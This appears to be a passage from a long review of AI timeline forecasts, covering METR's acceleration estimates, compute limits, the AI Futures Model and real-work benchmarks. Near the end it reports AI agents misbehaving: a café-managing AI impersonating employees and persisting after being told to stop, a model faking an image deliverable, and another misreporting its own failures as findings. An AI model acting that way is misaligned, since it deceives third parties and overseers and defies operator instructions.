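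Anthropic's system cards give a much calmer impression. In July Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. In September its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 similarly judged the model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Anthropic cited METR's tests in support, but METR (2026) had relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had only ten working days to try the model itself.

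These statements are about replacing researchers, so they do not contradict METR's finding of a doubling. A company can speed up a great deal while still needing all its researchers. METR had complained in May that Anthropic's argument about risk overlooked this possibility.

The separate acceleration threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is met, Cotra explains, when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in an unpublished version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly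 be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed the acceleration threshold. The company did not declare this when it released Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) objects strongly to that omission in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, because METR had published its estimate only days before. The dispute matters less for forecasting than for Anthropic's safety commitments, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with METR's uncertainty.

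### Whether research judgement is the remaining gap

Anthropic says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals. Researchers still decide which problems matter, which results to believe and when to give up on an approach. OpenAI describes nearly the same division of labour. It sorted the text its agents wrote by type of research work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence that the agents can't do such planning, because a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out and because OpenAI wants people to set its priorities.

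Tests of the models offer better evidence. In June, METR (2026) watched Mythos 5 work on an open-ended research task and make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In biology exercises for the Mythos 5.2 system card, graders found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", according to Mowshowitz. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work.

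Anthropic, however, reports an experiment from April in which agents ran a whole project on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves. Results were scored by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% in around a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000.

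That is more than execution. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always check whether an idea had worked. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A good researcher might have suspected this earlier and looked for one that would transfer. The experiment suggests that agents can supply much of the judgement within a project when there is a reliable score, but it gives little evidence about whether they can judge which projects are worth starting.

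Clark and Favaro argue that this last kind of judgement may matter less than people think. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that. They add that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny.

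The argument about incremental work is only partly convincing. Somebody still has to choose among thousands of possible small improvements, and each one needs chips to test. When agents can write the code for any experiment in an hour, the choice of experiment becomes more important, because labs will run out of chips long before they run out of ideas. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. But agents can be useful here without excellent taste. If they are somewhat worse than people at choosing but can try many more things, they may still make faster progress, at least where experiments are small and need little compute.

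The comparison with jokes is harder to assess. Models have often acquired abilities that critics thought were out of reach, and they did slowly improve on the next-step test. But developers can collect millions of examples of people explaining jokes, and they have much less data for training models to choose research directions, because a company makes few such decisions in a year and may not learn for months whether they were right.

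Models also lack skills other than judgement. In June METR found that Mythos 5 occasionally misread detailed instructions in difficult tasks, and it thought the model probably could not reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. When Anthropic asked 18 of its staff in April whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, one thought it already could, and four gave it an even chance after three months of work on its scaffold, according to *Section 2*. They saw managing its own work over a week as one of its main weaknesses compared with senior researchers. At OpenAI, people had to help with many tasks that took a few hours and whose goals were already set. A model could therefore improve a lot as a research assistant before its taste became the main obstacle.

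### Anthropic's three scenarios

Clark and Favaro describe three possible futures. In one, the trend stalls, either because AI might need a new design idea to gain the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or because chips and electricity might run short. Even then, they expect large changes, because most of the economy has barely begun to use existing models. They consider a stall unlikely, since every ability they can measure has kept improving along a similar curve.

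This reason is weaker than it sounds. Growth that will eventually level off looks exponential until shortly before it does, so we cannot predict from a steep curve when growth will slow. Several of Anthropic's measures also cover less than two years. And if research taste stopped improving, the amount of code Claude writes could keep rising for some time, so that measure would not reveal the problem right away.

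In the scenario they think most likely, AI does most of the work of developing AI while people still set the direction and judge the results. Each person can direct far more work than before, so a company of 100 could do what would otherwise take 10,000 people or more. Progress keeps speeding up, but the steps that have not yet sped up limit it, as code review already does.

In the remaining scenario, full recursive self-improvement, people would mostly check and oversee the work, and the pace would depend on computing power and how efficiently the models used it. Clark and Favaro are least certain about what this would mean for alignment. Models might find solutions that people have missed, but the rare misbehaviour of today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. Clark and Favaro would like the world to have the option of pausing before then. Even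 in this scenario, they expect much of life to change more slowly than AI does, because AI would not shorten, for example, a clinical trial that has to follow patients for decades.

The evidence since June mostly favours the middle scenario, at least for now. A stall should have slowed improvement, but METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Full self-improvement does not seem to have arrived either. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

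## Models that turn computing power and automation into dates

METR found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, but predicting when AGI will arrive also requires an estimate of how far AI still has to go. Forecasters build models that combine that estimate with growth in chips, research staff and AI's own contribution. Ajeya Cotra built the most influential early model in 2020. Its median date was about twenty years later than those from similar models today, mostly because of one bad estimate.

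### Biological anchors

Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when a company would be able to afford it. GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10²³ calculations. Nobody knew the figure for a human-level system, so she used several estimates from biology, which she called anchors. Some started from the computing power of the human brain and varied the length of time over which the AI would have to plan. The largest counted all the computation done by animals' brains over all of evolution. Cotra combined the anchors in a weighted average and projected when there would be enough effective compute. Her median estimate was around 2050.

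In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, found that Cotra's model had been right about a lot. Companies spent roughly as much on chips as she had predicted, and AI kept improving as they did so. Her big mistake was expecting better algorithms to get about 30% more out of the same chips each year, when the real figure was nearer 200%. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the roughly 3.6-fold she had expected.

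The difference in growth rates matters a lot over a long distance, and Alexander puts the distance at about twelve factors of ten. At 3.6-fold growth a year, AI would cover it in about 22 years, by 2042. At 10.7-fold, it would take about 12 years, until 2032. This calculation is much cruder than the actual models, but they behave similarly. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which added AI's help with research, gave a date of 2043. When John Crox put the observed growth rates into it in 2025, it gave 2030.

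Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months. Later research showed that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on algorithms than on any of her other main inputs. She had also used single values where a range would have better reflected the uncertainty, as Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out a few years later. Her model gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the median date in today's typical forecasts.

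*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes that one bad input explains the error. It argues that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong as well. A reader on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had largely determined the answer, and that if Cotra had used a better figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander doubted this because she had only one suitable study to work from. The reply was that she later shortened her timeline by changing about five other parts of the model, so she must have had some freedom. Nobody can test the suspicion now, but it applies to any model whose author has to guess many of the inputs.

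The corrected date of 2030 is close to many current forecasts, but this may just be because today's forecasters reason in the same way. AGI has not arrived, so the agreement does not prove the corrected model right.

### Why growth may slow around 2030

Computing power for AI grows partly because companies make more and better chips, and partly because AI takes a larger share of existing chips and capital. The second source has to run out, and it could do so soon at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced chips for AI. AI accounts for just under 60% of output on TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines in 2026 and a projected 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. 정 (2026) reports in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* that TSMC is also expanding these lines, from about 125,000 silicon wafers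 a month at the end of 2025 to 180,000 at the end of 2026.

If total wafer output grows by 40% in a year while AI's share rises from 60% to 86%, AI gets twice as many wafers as the year before. Once AI has all the wafers, its supply can grow only as fast as total output, by 40%. Computing power can grow faster than this, because chip designs improve and TSMC is adding lines for more advanced 2-nanometre chips. But Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found in September that both the 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre generations were still in short supply, along with the packaging that joins chips together. The shortage was already holding companies back in the spring. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, wrote that Anthropic would have added more revenue in February if it had had more computing power.

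Investment faces a similar limit. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October, and Tom's Hardware puts their 2025 total at about $410 billion. If their spending kept growing by 80% a year, it would reach $7.8 trillion in 2030, or roughly a quarter of the American economy. Growth in research staff is limited too. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland said that Anthropic had been roughly tripling its research workforce each year and could not keep doing so into the 2030s.

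Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power when Epoch made this estimate, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. The delay need not apply to individual training runs, at least for a while, because a company can give them a larger share of its chips.

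80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* concludes that AI companies will probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or see progress slow a great deal. An invented example shows how such a slowdown affects a forecast. A forecaster thinks AGI will take up to ten more tenfold increases in effective compute and is equally likely to arrive during each. Effective compute grows tenfold a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, after which each tenfold increase takes two and a half years. AGI then has a 10% chance of arriving in each year through 2030 and a 4% chance in each later year. This gives a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and a median arrival date in mid-2033. Another forecaster who agreed that the ten increases would take until 2045, but spread the probability evenly over those 19 years, would give only a 21% chance by the end of 2030.

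The slowdown does not in itself make early AGI more likely. Without it, the first forecaster would still give a 40% chance of AGI by 2030, but their median would be the end of 2031. The argument helps correct forecasts that treat every year alike, but it doesn't establish how much computation AGI needs, which was also the hard question in Cotra's model.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much slower growth in computing power would delay AI progress. In its model, AI's time horizon, the length of task it can manage, depends on training compute and algorithms. Researchers also need computing power for the experiments that produce better algorithms, so a slowdown affects both. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. In one illustrative scenario, AI that succeeds at half of month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. On METR's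 latest trend, however, AI would reach that point in autumn 2027, too early for a slowdown in 2030 to delay it. The model also rules out AI speeding up research enough to make up for the lost computing power.

Investors could also stop paying before the companies reach any physical limit. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. That fall will take time to affect the supply of chips. According to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), TSMC confirmed in October that it would spend a record $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, and it had nearly 25 construction projects under way. The extra 3-nanometre factory it announced that month will start mass production in the first half of 2028. TSMC said it was too early to give a spending figure for later years, so a loss of confidence would probably reduce its 2027 budget first and the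 number of chips a year or two later.

Alexander guessed on Astral Codex Ten that even a collapse in investment would cause a delay of only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy the data centres cheaply and carry on. A reader objected that nobody would then pay for new chip factories, so the world would add the same amount of computing power each year instead of a growing amount. The reader has the better argument about the 2030s. If a company starts with one unit of computing power and adds one each year, its stock doubles in the first year but grows by only a quarter in the fourth. Alexander's guess is more plausible for milestones that need only the chips already on order.

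TSMC expects the chip boom to last. Capacity's *TSMC's $1.5tn chip forecast signals decade of pressure* (2026) reports that the company raised its forecast for the 2030 chip market by half, to $1.5 trillion, with 55% of it from AI and other high-performance computing. TSMC sells the chips, so it has a reason to predict high demand, but it would also lose a lot of money if it built factories that nobody needed.

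### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

Lifland told AXRP that the year in the title of *AI 2027* was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing in early 2024. It did not come from a model. The numerical forecasts came later, when moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, and they mainly served to explain the group's reasoning. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved later, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

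For those forecasts, the group first extrapolated METR's time horizons to the point where AI could outperform a company's programmers by a wide margin. For each later milestone, it estimated how long human researchers would need without AI and divided that time by the speed-up from AI. In an example that Lifland gave from memory, three years of human work takes about seven months at five times the speed. In the story, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence in roughly a year.

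In December 2025 the group replaced this with the AI Futures Model, which covers the whole path in one simulation. It starts with the leading AI company's chips and staff. Researchers use the chips to find better algorithms, and both the chips and the algorithms increase effective compute. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of the coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone.

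By then the company can write any experiment quickly but has a limited number of chips to run it on, so further gains depend mostly on research taste. An AI with five times better taste gets five times as much from each experiment, so the improvement has nearly the same effect as having five times as many chips. In the model, an AI whose taste matches that of the best human researcher is a Superhuman AI Researcher. Its discoveries improve the algorithms, which gives the next AI better taste, and so on.

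Whether this loop speeds up depends on two numbers, which Lifland calls beta (β) and M. To make its algorithms ten times as efficient, a company has to multiply its accumulated research by 10^β. The more efficient algorithms then improve AI's taste enough to multiply monthly research by 10^M. Each tenfold gain therefore takes about 10^(β − M) times as long as the one before.

A fairly small difference in M can determine whether progress slows down or leads to an explosion. Suppose β is 1 and the first tenfold gain takes six months. If M is 0.9, the next two take 7.6 and 9.5 months, so progress gradually slows. If M is 1.1, they take 4.8 and 3.8 months, and the whole series would finish in about two and a half years, unless AI reached the limits of intelligence first.

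Nobody has measured M directly. The group estimates it by asking people at AI companies how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, and by looking at how fast AI has passed through the human range in other fields. AI Futures Project says that with the median values from December, each doubling of AI's speed-up takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster. Growth in chips adds to the effect of taste, so a short takeoff is possible even if improving taste alone doesn't make the doublings faster. With Lifland's values, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance that it does so within three. He raises these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

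The date of the Automated Coder also depends heavily on a guess about how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa points out that this is one of 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and can move the date from 2028 to 2049. Lifland chose its value partly by asking himself how much harder a 500-year task is than a 100-year task, a question for which there can be no data. Kokotajlo found that if doublings do not get easier at all, his own date for the Automated Coder is five years later, in 2034. With a faster doubling time of about four months, it comes forward again to 2030.

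### A forecast from three numbers

In August 2026 the group therefore switched its main method from time horizons to uplift in coding. It also published a version of the forecast with only three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so uplift minus one measures AI's contribution, and the group assumes that this doubles at regular intervals. The time until the Automated Coder arrives is then:

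t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median values are 2 for today's uplift (u), 20 for the uplift at the Automated Coder (U) and five months for the doubling time of uplift minus one (d). Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2028.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed to reach 20 | Date if each takes 5 months | Date if each takes 10 months |
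|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.6 | Spring 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 2 | 4.2 | Spring 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 4 | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 | Autumn 2028 |

The starting values of 1.2 and 4 are close to the extremes of the evidence, which come from METR's experiment outside the companies and Anthropic's survey of its own staff. At the faster rate, the dates they give are only about 20 months apart. Even Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030. The choice of target doesn't matter much either. The full model puts the uplift at 32 when the Automated Coder arrives, and using that as the target would add less than four months.

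As in Cotra's model, the growth rate matters most, and here it comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Their estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's usual trend, and then to five because Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expect slower growth.

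He argues that staff who exaggerate do not distort the growth rate, as long as they exaggerate by the same factor each time. That is true, but the factor may rise from one survey to the next, since enthusiasm for a new tool can grow faster than its usefulness. Someone who thinks the real uplift is 1.2 because the surveys are unreliable also has little reason to trust the growth rate from the same surveys, so early 2032 is a more consistent date for them than spring 2029.

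The formula also assumes that AI will take over the last coding tasks as steadily as it took over the earlier ones. Under Amdahl's law, if AI does its share of the coding almost instantly, an uplift of 2 means that AI does half the work, and an uplift of 20 means it does 95%. Uplift minus one is then the ratio of automated work to remaining work, and the formula assumes that this ratio keeps doubling. If a tenth of the work can't be automated, uplift never gets above 10, and the formula's date passes without an Automated Coder.

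Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland for the August forecast, gives one reason why some work might be hard to automate. AI's usefulness may come to depend on whether people can trust its reasoning and motives, which may improve more slowly than its technical skill. He cut the full model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly for this reason and partly to allow for problems nobody has thought of.

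### How the dates have moved

The group's forecast dates moved later for most of 2025 and earlier in 2026. The table gives its median dates for TED-AI, which is AI at the level of the top human experts.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | A smaller effect from AI's early help with research |
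| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding than expected |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New estimates from uplift and revenue |

The move to later dates came more from correcting the model than from disappointing AI progress. The 2025 version assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast for as long as that help lasted. But researchers find the easier improvements first, so the same help produces less and less. Correcting this and an overestimate of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding pushed the date for automated coding back about two years. AI Futures Project attributes about one more year each to slower growth in chips and staff, to the chips that experiments need, and to new values for other inputs, for a total delay of about five years. Lifland had also lengthened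 his timeline in July 2025, partly because of METR's first experiment with developers.

The April update, by contrast, was mostly a response to events. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from five and a half months to four, after new models kept up the fast pace of 2024 and 2025. In December he had thought it more likely than not that the trend would slow within a year or two. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by up to six months. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

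In August the dates hardly changed, but Kokotajlo became more confident in them because time horizons, uplift and revenue all pointed to nearly the same date. His comparison of events with the pace of *AI 2027* also suggested mid-2027 or early 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the methods depend heavily on how well coding agents are doing and the same few people chose the inputs for every one. They tried not to look at the results first, but admit that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. In November the group moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher earlier again, to 2027, which is still its forecast.

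Readers may still see 2034 given as the group's date for AGI. The date comes from press reports on the December model, but it was for superintelligence, as eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* correctly states. According to AI Futures Project, some newspapers also presented the model's output with Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's opinion. After three updates towards earlier dates, neither man still forecasts 2034.

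### Whether chips and harder ideas limit the feedback loop

An AI company with a million tireless programmers would still have to wait for its experiments to run. Lifland told AXRP that unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold in his model if taste did not improve. Kwa's simpler model for METR has just eight parameters and makes the limit easier to see:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

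S is the efficiency of the company's software, and S′ is the rate at which it improves. L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research work that AI has automated, and C is computing power. People work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so when AI has automated 99% of the work, each remaining task gets a hundred times as much human labour as before. But the exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and extra computing power speed up progress, and Kwa thinks α is only about 0.1 to 0.35. If α is 0.2, a hundred times as much labour makes progress only two and a half times as fast.

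METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic is hard to reconcile with such a low value. If AI alone made the company's progress 1.8 times as fast, then with α at 0.2 it must have multiplied research labour nearly 19-fold. Even with α at 0.35, the top of Kwa's range, the figure is more than fivefold, which is higher than Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring. Chips may therefore limit research less than Kwa assumed. AI could also be helping in ways the formula leaves out, for example by making code run faster so the same chips can run more experiments. Or METR's estimate of AI's contribution, which was partly a guess, may be too high.

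People who expect a fast takeoff also reply that AI with better research taste could get around a shortage of chips by running fewer useless experiments. The evidence that AI is acquiring such taste is mixed. The August update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. But the tasks had answers that a computer could check, and in Anthropic's own test earlier in the year, Claude seldom improved on a researcher's good decisions.

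Lifland also points out that companies choose their research partly according to what is scarce. Today labour is expensive, so they favour ideas they can test with more chips. If labour were almost free, they could turn to problems that take a lot of thought and little computation. This would weaken the limit but probably not remove it, since a company eventually has to train a large model to see whether its ideas work at full scale. Until August, the group's forecasting model left out part of this training. It let AI benefit from new algorithms without first training a new AI model to use them, and correcting that made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

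The other limit is that ideas get harder to find. The higher β is, the faster the research needed for each new software improvement grows. The AI Futures Project estimates β from AI progress since the early or mid-2010s, which stayed fast only because the field added far more people and chips. With the project's December median values, ideas get harder to find slightly faster than AI's taste improves, so taste alone cannot keep a takeoff going, and the number of chips has to grow too.

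This makes the expected slowdown around 2030 more important. If companies automate research in 2028, the supply of chips will still be growing fast, but if they do so in 2034, it may not be. In the group's simulations, early automation tends to go with a short takeoff, though mainly because both happen when AI needs relatively little computation to improve. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right. He argues that if automation comes late, companies will already have a huge stock of chips, and the first AI able to do research could use them all at once.

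Even with a weak feedback loop, AGI could arrive before the dates that researchers give in surveys. Kwa's model leaves out research taste, rules out full automation and assumes that growth in chips slows after 2029, but it still gives a median of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research. To get a date after 2036, Kwa had to assume both that ideas quickly get harder to find and that AI needs a very large gain in efficiency to take over more of the work. He built the model in about 15 hours, and most of its inputs are educated guesses, so he puts little weight on the exact year. The result also depends on AI taking over the last and least clearly defined research tasks along the same smooth curve as the first ones. When Kwa built the model in early 2026, AI was doing at most half of the work.

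## Performance on open-ended work and the case for later dates

The best argument for later dates is that the methods that automated other tasks may not work on those last, badly defined ones. With reinforcement learning, a model can practise coding thousands of times a day while a program marks every attempt, but nobody can train a model to run a café this way. Each attempt would take months and need a real café, and the profit might depend more on the weather than on the manager's decisions.

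Reinforcement learning is inefficient even where it works. Wiblin cites an estimate by Toby Ord that models may learn only a millionth as much from each unit of computing power this way as they did from training to predict the next word. A model may reason for hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its final answer was right. Work with slow or ambiguous feedback gives it even less to learn from.

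This would matter little if skill at checkable work carried over to everything else. In early 2025 many people in the industry hoped it would, because training models to follow instructions had generalised surprisingly well. But the new reasoning models got much better at mathematics, logic and code and still could not book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened their own timeline. Agents improved a great deal that winter, but Wiblin attributes this to training specifically on agents' tasks. If every kind of work needs its own training, AI could become superhuman at programming and remain mediocre at running a shop for years. That would make the LEAP experts' twenty-year gap between reliable software agents and AGI plausible.

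People outside the companies don't know how much skill carries over. Wiblin suspects that the companies have run experiments on this and not published them. Outsiders have to judge from how well models do on tasks that resemble real jobs.

### From single tasks to paid projects

OpenAI's GDPval is the least demanding of these tests. People with long experience in 44 professions wrote well-specified computer tasks from their own work, and graders compare a model's answer with a human's. In September 2025 the best models won about 40% of the time. By July 2026 the graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. People graded the first results and AI graded the later ones, which probably raises the models' scores. But less than a year earlier AI graders had preferred the human answers, so much of the improvement must be real. The main weakness of GDPval is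 that somebody has already divided the job into clear tasks.

Vending-Bench 2 simulates a small business in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can. Models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, while the test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. The best strategy is to talk suppliers into nearly giving the stock away, then sell only items with very high margins, but models seldom stop to work this out. Some recent models also score lower because their developers trained them not to use cutthroat tactics, so a low score does not necessarily indicate poor judgement.

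AA-Briefcase, which appeared in summer 2026, tests models on a month of work in fields such as product management. The model has to sort through thousands of untidy files and satisfy people who want different things. Fable 5 led at first, but it fully completed only about 3% of tasks. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 later beat it by 146 Elo points, which by the usual formula means graders would prefer Opus 5's work about 70% of the time. That is a large gain, but it doesn't show how close either model is to a competent employee.

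The Remote Labor Index does make that comparison, using paid freelance work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes its 240 projects, which come from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the projects were worth about $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. The AI gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human reviewers compare this with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

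| Date | Model | Success rate | Equivalent out of 240 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | About 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The November scores come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the July ones from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In June, Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a research lead at Scale AI, which helped create the index, did not expect rapid gains, but within five months the top score was ten times as high. According to 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026), she thought at the time that agents were still poor at understanding the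 brief, finishing every part and fitting the parts together.

Some of the improvement came from better scaffolding. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that in July the Center for AI Safety added a second agent to play a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project and the other models $50. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, well above the average freelancer's price. So in July AI could do some of this work, but would not necessarily have saved a client money.

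When the center also tried using AI reviewers in place of humans, they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model. These overestimates are a good reason to discount GDPval's later results. Developers who use AI graders to train models on open-ended work may likewise reward work that only looks good.

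The index still leaves out many difficulties of real jobs, such as a client who changes her mind halfway through, because each project is self-contained. Even so, a rise from 6 projects to 99 in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with the view that AI improves only at tasks a computer can check. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this rise enough to show that Fable 5.2 can do work that AI couldn't do before. He also notes that the older Opus 5.5 still scores slightly higher than Fable 5.2 on AA-Briefcase and a version of GDPval, so progress on open-ended work is uneven.

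### Inside an organisation

An employee has to meet the standards of a particular workplace, many of them unwritten. Epoch AI tested whether AI models could meet its own standards, using six models and 11 tasks from its work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. These models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. While running a pilot experiment, Astra limited output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

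Each of these pieces of work would have gone back for revision, so meeting 65% of the criteria does not mean saving 65% of the labour. The following month Epoch tested two newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the standard. A company can be very far from automating a job even with the same model that completes 41% of freelance projects.

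Employees also have to notice problems that nobody has asked about. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, includes a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax exemption on up to $250,000 of gains. A grader who checked only that answer would have given it full marks, but the agent did not mention that she would probably lose the exemption if the sale were delayed past August 2027.

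### Agents in charge of real projects and shops

The AI Village gives groups of models open-ended projects in the real world, such as raising money or organising an event. By July 2026 the models had raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 of merchandise and attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. Earlier models lost track of their tasks and needed people to intervene. Newer ones stay on task but plan for far too long. Wiblin found the record hard to summarise because the models, the projects and the technical setup all changed during the experiment.

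Andon Labs went further and put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Mona, the AI that manages the café, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and usually orders the food on time. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no way to cook them. It made up a floor plan when it applied for outdoor seating, and it impersonated an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence. After its operators told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. In two months the café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to about $2,000.

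The San Francisco shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in three months, mostly because of rent. Its AI manager handles daily operations passably but does hardly any long-term strategic planning.

These losses are weaker evidence than they seem. Most new cafés fail under human owners too, and nobody ran a similar café with a human manager for comparison. The mistakes are stronger evidence, because few human managers would keep impersonating their colleagues after being caught. Both businesses also ran on models from the first half of 2026, before the big gains on the Remote Labor Index.

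### Best performance and reliable performance

A model that can do a task may not do it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models answer 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers grouped the questions into families of four close variants and ran each question several times on 18 models.

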